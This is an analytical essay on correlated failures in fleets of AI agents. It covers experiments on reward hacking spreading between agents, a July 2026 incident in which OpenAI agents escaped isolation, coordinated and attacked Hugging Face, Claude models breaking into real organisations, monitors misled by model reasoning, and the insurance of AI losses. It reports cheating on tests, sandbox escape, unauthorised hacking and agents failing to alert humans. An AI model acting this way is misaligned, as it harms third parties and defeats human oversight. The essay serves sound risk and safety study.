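Agents that work together read each other's work, so one agent's misconduct can cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

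When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file listing the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for the older model gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

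Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. The file gave agents both a working method and a sign of what the system would allow. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not record whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the file marked it as accepted.

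Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In the worked comparison, a higher r made bad years worse but left the expected number of failures at 100. Contagion of this kind is worse because it also raises the expected number. At the rates Vaid measured, 10,000 agents working separately would cheat on about 700 tasks, but the same agents would cheat on about 9,400 if each had seen an accepted cheat. An employer that tested one agent at a time would measure the 7% rate and budget for that. Wells Fargo's staff also spread improper sales methods between branches, but they had to move or talk to each other to do so, while a shared file can reach every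 agent at once.

But this fault is easier to remove than one in the model's weights, which every replacement copy would share. Agents with an empty file and no statement about how the system accepted work cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had begun with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An employer could therefore probably reduce cheating by restarting its agents and deleting the cheats from their shared files, although Vaid did not test deletion.

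The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. They can't show how often an outbreak would start on its own at a real company, or whether it would resemble the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Errors could also spread from models to people, but Spiro found no clear sign of this among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's launch. Spiro's study had 179 suitable questions, so it would probably have missed a small effect.

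### Using several suppliers

An employer could make joint failures less likely by dividing the work among models from several developers, but the measured benefit is modest. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the correlation fell from 0.906 between copies of one model to 0.591 between different models. If 10,000 agents all face the same question, they are worth 1.10 independent agents when they all use one model and about 1.53 when they are divided equally among five models.

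Results vary more in experiments where models judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two.

The earlier example of a company with $20 million of capital and 10,000 copies that share a fault can help show how such correlations could affect the risk of ruin. Suppose the company now uses 2,000 copies from each of five suppliers. Each supplier's model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes all its copies fail and costs the company $20 million. The company can just survive one such fault in a year if it then rebuilds its capital, but two would close it. Suppose also that joint failures come from rare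 events that hit all five suppliers at once, and that their other failures are independent.

| Correlation between suppliers' failures | Chance of ruin in a year | Chance of ruin within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.26% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.62% | 17% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 26% |

The expected loss is $1 million a year in every row. Using five independent suppliers would cut the risk of ruin by about nine tenths, and using five with a correlation of 0.6 would still cut it by more than a third. Such a reduction is probably worth paying for if the alternative is closing the business. But the correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 are close to those that researchers measured on ordinary test questions, and nobody knows whether rare, expensive failures are more correlated than that or less.

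Mixing models can also raise the average error. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% smaller than the average for teams that each used only one of the five, but no mixture clearly beat the most accurate model. An employer who adds weaker models for variety may therefore reduce the chance of disaster but get more everyday errors.

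Choosing a different company also doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after controlling for accuracy and, where known, design. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a company, but they tested only seven models, which gave them few same-company pairs to compare. They also showed that mixing models removes the correlation that comes from each family's training, but not the correlation that comes from reading the same news.

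Kim and colleagues simulated how this would affect job applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants with an AI model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. When the 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models therefore prevented many of the joint rejections, but many remained, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

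Models sometimes behave very differently, so a second supplier could be more useful for catching misconduct than for catching mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. One such agent on a team might provide the early warning that worked so well. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2026, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Employers therefore shouldn't assume that one company's models will always be more honest.

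Tieman and Markou suggest choosing suppliers whose models' answers share few patterns of wording and structure. To estimate how many patterns two models share, they measured how well a compression program could shrink the models' answers to open-ended prompts when it processed them together, adjusting for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 among those with the fewest. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no relation to this agreement.

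An employer can also measure joint failure directly, without deciding how much agreement is normal. It could give two models the same 1,000 cases from its own past work and count the cases both get wrong. If each model fails on 50 cases and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same two or three. If both fail on the same 30, the second model would catch only 20 of the first one's 50 errors. This count is enough to decide whether the second model is worth paying for as a routine check. But 1,000 ordinary cases are unlikely to include the rare condition that would make both models fail everywhere at once.

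## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

A rare condition of this kind arose at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, began exchanging messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models.

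These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

The agents got around restrictions that should have isolated them from one another and from the internet. Most had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

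### Six weeks of warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and they let the run continue |
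| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI finds that they had taken administrator control of it and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them with the attack |
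| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

The people who led the response in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the weakness they had found, and the rebuilding happened to delete the agents' messages. Within about a day of the restart, the agents were exchanging messages again, although the deletion might have been expected to help, because agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated when they started with an empty file. Most of the restarted agents ran on an internal research model that had been in training while earlier agents were using the first set of messages, and OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The tendency was therefore probably in the model's weights, where deleting messages could not remove it.

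### What the agents took and what they could have done

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, collected passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. They went from access to one server to administrator access on several clusters, or groups of linked servers, in less than 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. The company found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and its report does not estimate the damage elsewhere in dollars.

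The agents did less harm than their access allowed. One of them held a key that could have restarted or deleted machines Hugging Face was using. It decided that using the key this way would be too ethically risky, but it continued with other parts of the attack. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. These choices limited the loss, but we can learn little from them about how large it could have been. The maximum loss depends on what the agents could access, just as a clerk who takes $100 from a safe holding $1 million could have taken all of it.

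In September, independent researchers found traces of agents on more websites. Reuters reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers, which OpenAI said were unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. The posts appeared under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by 10 September the researchers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* described the activity on these other sites as closer to spam than to hacking, and quoted OpenAI as saying it had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack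 in severity or scale.

### How far the agents failed together

Of the 700 attacking agents, about 665 (95%) were copies of OpenAI's internal research model. The other 35 or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

If all the copies had acted alike, either every agent or none would have joined. OpenAI has not released exactly how many agents it launched, but if it was 30,000, only 2.3% took part. This low rate is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because most agents never found the messages and so never had to choose whether to join.

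Among the agents that did find them, the failures were far from independent. METR counted 533 agents that had been reading or writing messages for at least four hours when the attack began. If each had joined independently at a rate of 2.3%, about 12 would have taken part. More than 90% did, or at least 480. A single value of r describes this badly, because the correlation was low among agents working alone and very high among those in contact.

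The agents' failures were correlated partly because the agents faced tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were only 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange when it let them reason for longer. An employer could remove some of this correlation by giving agents a safe way to report that a task is impossible.

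The rest came from contact between agents. The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one announced a breakthrough. A single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to run experiments for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had concluded it should not attack a real company, but carried on after receiving a "GO" from another agent. Vaid's agents had copied a way of cheating from their teammates, whereas these agents also adopted one another's aims.

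A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. If 1,200 employees had witnessed the attack and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would have been about six in a million. Some agents thought they had no way to reach anyone, which would explain part of the silence, but they did not look for one.

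### Whether restricted access caps the loss

An employer may reply that it can cap its losses by limiting what each agent can reach. If an agent can open only one customer's file or spend only $500, the employer knows the maximum loss, however the agent behaves and however many copies share its faults. Banks limit traders' positions for the same reason. Ten thousand copies with a $500 limit each could cost the employer at most $5 million, even if they all failed on the same day.

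This argument is good when the limit on losses holds. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be capable of almost no damage, since each should have been able to attack only a practice program. But they got around the restrictions, so the damage they could do was limited only by what they could then reach, much as Leeson's losses at Barings were limited only by the money London would send him.

Agents that share discoveries can weaken several barriers at once. Suppose three barriers separate an agent from the outside world, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past any one of them.

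| Agents | Chance that at least one gets past all three barriers |
|---|---|
| One agent | one in a billion |
| 1,200 agents working separately | about one in 830,000 |
| 1,200 agents that share every discovery | about 34% |

If 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a given barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. If the agents share what they find, all of them can then get past it, and the chance of passing all three barriers is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. But a security engineer who tested one agent at a time would judge these barriers almost perfect. The figures are invented, and some discoveries would be hard to pass on.

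Sharing also undermines limits on each agent's resources. OpenAI gave every agent a budget for its task. METR found that the agent that started the main message exchange gave its notes to an agent that joined later, which had the same task and a much larger budget and went on to direct hundreds of others. Any limit meant to contain the total loss has to apply to the group as well as to each agent.

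Some safeguards held. Hugging Face's systems refused one GPT-5.6 Sol agent's requests for wider access, and the agents tried to change Hugging Face's own code, but no changes were released to its users. The agents compromised an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, but Modal said the isolation between its customers was not breached. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Luck may also have helped, because many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

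The limits failed where agents shared a service and where other people had been careless. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI had no control over these, so it could not have calculated the ceiling by listing the permissions it had granted. An agent's ceiling depends on the security of everything it can contact. It is much easier to be confident about a ceiling when the agent has no outside connection, or when a bank enforces the spending limit on an account the agent cannot alter. OpenAI has since cut connections and added independent layers of isolation. An employer that needs its agents to read email and browse the web cannot isolate them nearly as much.

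### One incident in 35,000 test runs

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model instructed to break into a fictional company broke into real organisations instead. The model had been told in its prompt that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open.

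In the most serious incident, Claude obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the website removed it about an hour later. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised the company was real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

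In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Four incidents in 141,006 runs would be about one in 35,000, a better record than most shops could expect from their clerks. Whether the loss is tolerable also depends on the cost of each incident and the number of runs. If each incident costs $100,000, the expected cost of a run rises by about $3, which many employers would pay. If each costs $1 billion, it rises by about $28,000. At the same rate, an employer whose 10,000 copies each did 100 tasks a day would have about 28 incidents a day.

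One in 35,000 is not a clean rate, either. The fourth incident came from a batch of records that the first search had missed, so it was apparently not among the 141,006 runs. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs with an incident, in the first search | 6 in 141,006, or one in 23,500 |
| Incidents, in the first search | 3 in 141,006, or one in 47,000 |
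| Incidents, in a later search of many kinds of record | 4 in 481 million, or one in 120 million |
| Severely harmful acts by Claude Mythos 5 in a recreation of its incident | about 80% |
| The same for two newer Claude models | about 30% |

The recreation is the most informative of these for an employer with many copies. The low rates probably reflect how rarely the triggering conditions occurred together: an order to attack, an open connection and no legitimate way to finish. If 10,000 copies of Mythos 5 faced those conditions on the same morning, about 8,000 might act harmfully. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems, because the recreation was a simulation and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that it was one.

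Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the first search, which overlooked a whole batch of records and so missed one incident in four. If the misses had been scattered at random, an employer could roughly correct for them by raising its estimate by a third. But the search would have missed every incident in that batch, even if there had been 50, so errors in measuring losses can be as correlated as the losses themselves.

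Using AI to check AI caused trouble in both investigations. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. METR had so many long records to read that it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no case of Sol lying but could not rule out that Sol had misled it. The agents had also altered entries in at least 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments.

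In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment, but after more tests it concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. This affects the remedy, because closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents without correcting this tendency. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

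### OpenAI's response and the wider fears

OpenAI could withdraw its whole workforce, which no employer of people can do. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, although it found and stopped another version on 29 July. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Automated monitors now check the reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

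OpenAI concluded that its models had learned to cheat on tests, persist with impossible tasks, communicate without permission and adopt one another's goals. It also blamed its own slow response and said the models lacked safeguards that its commercial products have. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from tests that OpenAI ran after it knew what to look for, so they are probably optimistic.

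A hundredfold reduction would still not make a large fleet safe. In the example of the three barriers, suppose it lowers each agent's chance of getting past a barrier to one in 100,000. The chance that 1,200 cooperating agents get past all three then falls from 34% to about one in 590,000. But a million cooperating agents would almost certainly get past all three.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts took the attack as a sign that the company's models had reached a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. This figure is not an estimate of the damage. OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately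 use similar groups of agents for more sophisticated attacks.

None of those larger harms occurred in July. Hugging Face kept operating and could replace the stolen passwords and keys, but it could not undo the copying of its private code. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to damage the company. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the same agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and the internal model was no longer available for METR to test.

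## What insurers do with AI losses

Insurers take on other organisations' expected losses for a price. If a fault shared by thousands of copies of an AI system were just another expected loss, an insurer should be willing to cover it for a little more than the average cost of the claims. Since late 2025, however, many US insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. They may be avoiding correlated losses in particular, or any losses they don't yet understand.

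### Why correlated losses cost more to insure

A premium has to cover the expected claims, the insurer's running costs, and the cost of the capital that the insurer holds to pay claims in bad years. The investors who supply this capital may lose it, so they want a higher return than a safe bond would give them. Leaving out running costs:

Premium = expected loss + c × (claims in a bad year − premium)

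Here c is the extra yearly return that investors demand, and the part in brackets is the capital they must supply to pay claims that the premium would not cover.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like those in the worked comparison, each with an expected loss of $1 million a year. It wants to be able to pay every claim in 249 years out of 250. Its investors want an extra 10% a year.

| Workforce at each of the 100 companies | Total claims in a 1-in-250 year | Premium per company |
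|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clerks | $103 million | $1.00 million |
| 10,000 copies, with a different model at every company | $400 million | $1.27 million |
| 10,000 copies, with the companies divided equally among three models | $3.33 billion | $3.94 million |
| 10,000 copies, with the same model at every company | $10 billion | $10 million |

When each company uses a different model, all the copies within a company still fail together and cost it $100 million. But failures at different companies are independent, so the insurer can protect each company from ruin for only 27% more than its expected loss. Pooling achieves nothing if every company uses the same model, because all 100 customers fail together. The company in the earlier ruin calculation earned $3 million a year before losses, so it could not have paid a $10 million premium.

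Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. But insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", he said in a remark quoted in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Ten thousand claims of $1 million each would total $10 billion, at least 20 times the single loss he thought insurers could bear.

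### Exclusions and silence

Most US commercial insurers use standard policy forms from a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. Form CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. Form CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

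AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from coverage. Berkley's exclusion applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees, and it bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option.

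More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. These figures don't establish a mass withdrawal, because a filing only gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion. AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

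RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the filings with AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. RAND found no data on how many insurers use Verisk's exclusions, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). The filings therefore can't support the claim in Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader.

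RAND divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them, and those whose policies don't mention AI. The last group is the largest, although RAND identified it by elimination. A customer whose policy doesn't mention AI may well be covered but can't be sure until a claim arises. After the attack on Hugging Face, a guide advised security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors might not cover damage by a rogue agent.

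More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The report's contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI developers. Insurers therefore already bear a great deal of AI risk, but this is poor evidence that they consider it tolerable, since they have mostly not charged for it and may not know they have it.

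### Dedicated policies and their limits

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system exceeds that rate. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, puts the limit on Munich Re's cover at $50 million. According to CSIS, the start-up Armilla offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report by Trout and colleagues, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover.

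According to the October report, insurers that specialise in AI think the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI faced $10 billion in claims, its reported cover would pay 3% of them. Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, said there was too little insurance capacity for every aspect of the risk the AI boom is creating, but that this was changing. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both men earn money when companies buy insurance, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap, but the small limits on actual policies support their claims.

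A policy limit protects an insurer from one huge claim, but not from thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 companies held $50 million policies and all claimed in full, the claims would total $500 billion. Aon estimated the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at $735 billion in mid-2025. An insurer that fears a shared fault therefore has to restrict both the number and size of its policies, or exclude losses from that fault.

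Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes events that could cause "widespread" losses at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for now, with insurers covering a customer's own agents but excluding losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. AXA XL, another large insurer, covers businesses that build or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS attributes this to the insurer's need to inspect the system, but the restriction also excludes the most widely shared models.

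### Other reasons to exclude AI

Chubb excludes correlated AI failures but still covers isolated ones. Verisk's forms and Berkley's exclusion remove coverage for both, which suggests that correlation is not insurers' only concern. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the mistake cost the airline C$812 and affected no other company, but a broad enough exclusion would rule out coverage for such mistakes too.

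One obvious reason for the exclusions is a lack of data. CSIS compares that C$812 with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. A premium based on an average of such figures would be little more than a guess. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market about AI risk and found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. The law is also unsettled. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the exclusions.

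Most losses so far have been of other kinds. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. In a separate database, 599 of 713 incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. Few of these cases seem to have required many copies of an AI system to fail together.

Insurers may also hope to sell the cover they exclude as a separate policy. According to the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), they are adding exclusions while marketing AI policies as a new product, much as they did with cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings about AI overblown and part of a campaign to sell such policies. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, explains the exclusions more favourably,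 saying that without them some insurers would refuse to cover the customer at all.

New insurers are entering the market, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic accounts. Testudo launched its product in January 2026, and the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted" because a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to develop. Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing.

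The exclusions as a whole are therefore weak evidence about correlated failure, but the differences between policies are more informative. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. Some insurers openly offer cover for losses caused by a model's invented facts or declining accuracy. The only obstacle the researchers considered new was the failure of a model that many insurers' customers share. They relied on public statements, which may describe broader cover than the contracts provide. Martin Eling reached a similar conclusion in an academic study described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but would find simultaneous failures at many organisations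 much harder.

### How claims could arrive together

RAND identifies five ways AI could produce many claims at once. One is dependence on a common model, as in the worked comparison. Another is an attack that exploits the same weakness in many AI systems, even if they run different models. AI could also make existing kinds of cyberattack cheaper and faster, including attacks on companies that don't use AI.

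What RAND calls a "legal shock" can happen without any malfunction. Suppose 5,000 employers use AI to screen job applicants, and a court rules that a common way of doing so is discriminatory. Applicants could sue all 5,000 over decisions made years earlier, even though the employers used different models and the software worked as its makers intended. Having a backup supplier would not protect the employers from these claims.

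Berninger, quoted in Actuarial Review, says language models don't affect a thousand organisations at once in the way that insurers fear. But he adds that if an attacker who could carry out 10 attacks a week can now carry out 100, the result might start to look similar. Such an increase in attacks would raise the expected loss as well as its spread.

Customers divided among several suppliers are cheaper to insure, as in the premium example with three independent models. The real market is close to that level of concentration. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80% of deployments, but unlike the models in the example, their failures would probably be partly correlated. A company that could switch to another model within minutes might also avoid most of the cost of an outage. Switching would help much less if the first model had been giving plausible but wrong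 answers for months.

An insurer can reward such precautions only if it knows about them. If it can't tell whether its customers use 100 different models or one, the right premium in the example could be anywhere from $1.27 million to $10 million. Charging too little could ruin the insurer, and charging too much would drive away the safest customers, so excluding the risk may be sensible even if the true correlation is low.

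### Hurricanes, terrorism and nuclear accidents

Correlation alone doesn't make a loss uninsurable. Homeowners can buy insurance against hurricanes, even though a single hurricane can damage 100,000 homes in a day. Insurers also cover terrorism and nuclear accidents.

Insurers manage hurricane risk by spreading the losses over more capital. A local insurer buys reinsurance, so that a company in Zurich or Bermuda pays part of its claims. The reinsurer also covers Japanese earthquakes and European floods, which a storm in Florida doesn't make more likely. Some of the risk goes to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose value if a specified disaster happens. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, modeled insured catastrophe losses worldwide are $171 billion in an average year, about $477 billion in a 1-in-100 year and over $600 billion in a 1-in-250 year. The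 1-in-250 year is therefore roughly 3.5 times as bad as the average. For the companies that all share one AI model, it is 100 times as bad as the average, because a fault in the model is present in Florida, Japan and Europe at the same time.

The objection is still partly right. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, or around 14% of reinsurers' capital, which reinsurers could pay for if they all shared the loss. City St George's, a university in London, says the insurance industry as a whole could likewise have afforded losses on the scale of the 11 September 2001 attacks, but that too much of such a loss could fall on one insurer.

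Governments had to help spread the losses from terrorism. After IRA bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the market, the British government and insurers created Pool Re, in which insurers share terrorism losses with state support. In 2002 the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which commits the federal government to pay part of the largest losses. France and Germany set up their own schemes.

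Nuclear power needed state help from the start. In the 1950s no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. In its present form, the Act works in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | First |
| Industry pool | Every reactor operator, through a charge after the accident | When damage exceeds the private insurance |
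| Federal support | Taxpayers, to the extent that Congress decides | When damage exceeds the pool |

The Act also caps the total that operators must pay, so each operator knows the most it can owe. Insurers only have to cover the first layer. Because every operator pays for an accident at any reactor, each has a reason to care how safely the others run theirs.

CSIS favours a scheme for AI similar to the one for nuclear power, and cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the United States has only about 100 commercial reactors, all at known sites, whereas a faulty AI model might harm thousands of businesses in different ways. Somebody would have to decide which losses belonged to the event, and such disputes can last for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued over about $1.4 billion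 of damage from a 2017 cyberattack, which the insurers regarded as an act of war, and settled only in January 2024.

The number of contributors matters too. A $20 billion charge is $200 million each when divided among 100 reactors, but $4 billion each when divided among five AI developers. The disaster might also leave the developer that caused it unable to pay.

Private insurers cover terrorism and nuclear accidents because somebody else has agreed to bear the largest losses, so these examples support the objection less than hurricanes do.

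### Who bears the loss above the limit

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays but doesn't reduce the harm. If a company with a $50 million policy causes $5 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1%. The company may pay some of the rest before it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear what remains.

Contracts also pass losses on to customers. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for claims such as copyright infringement. A firm that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $6 million through the service's errors could recover at most 1% of its loss. Other developers have similar terms. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents attacked it.

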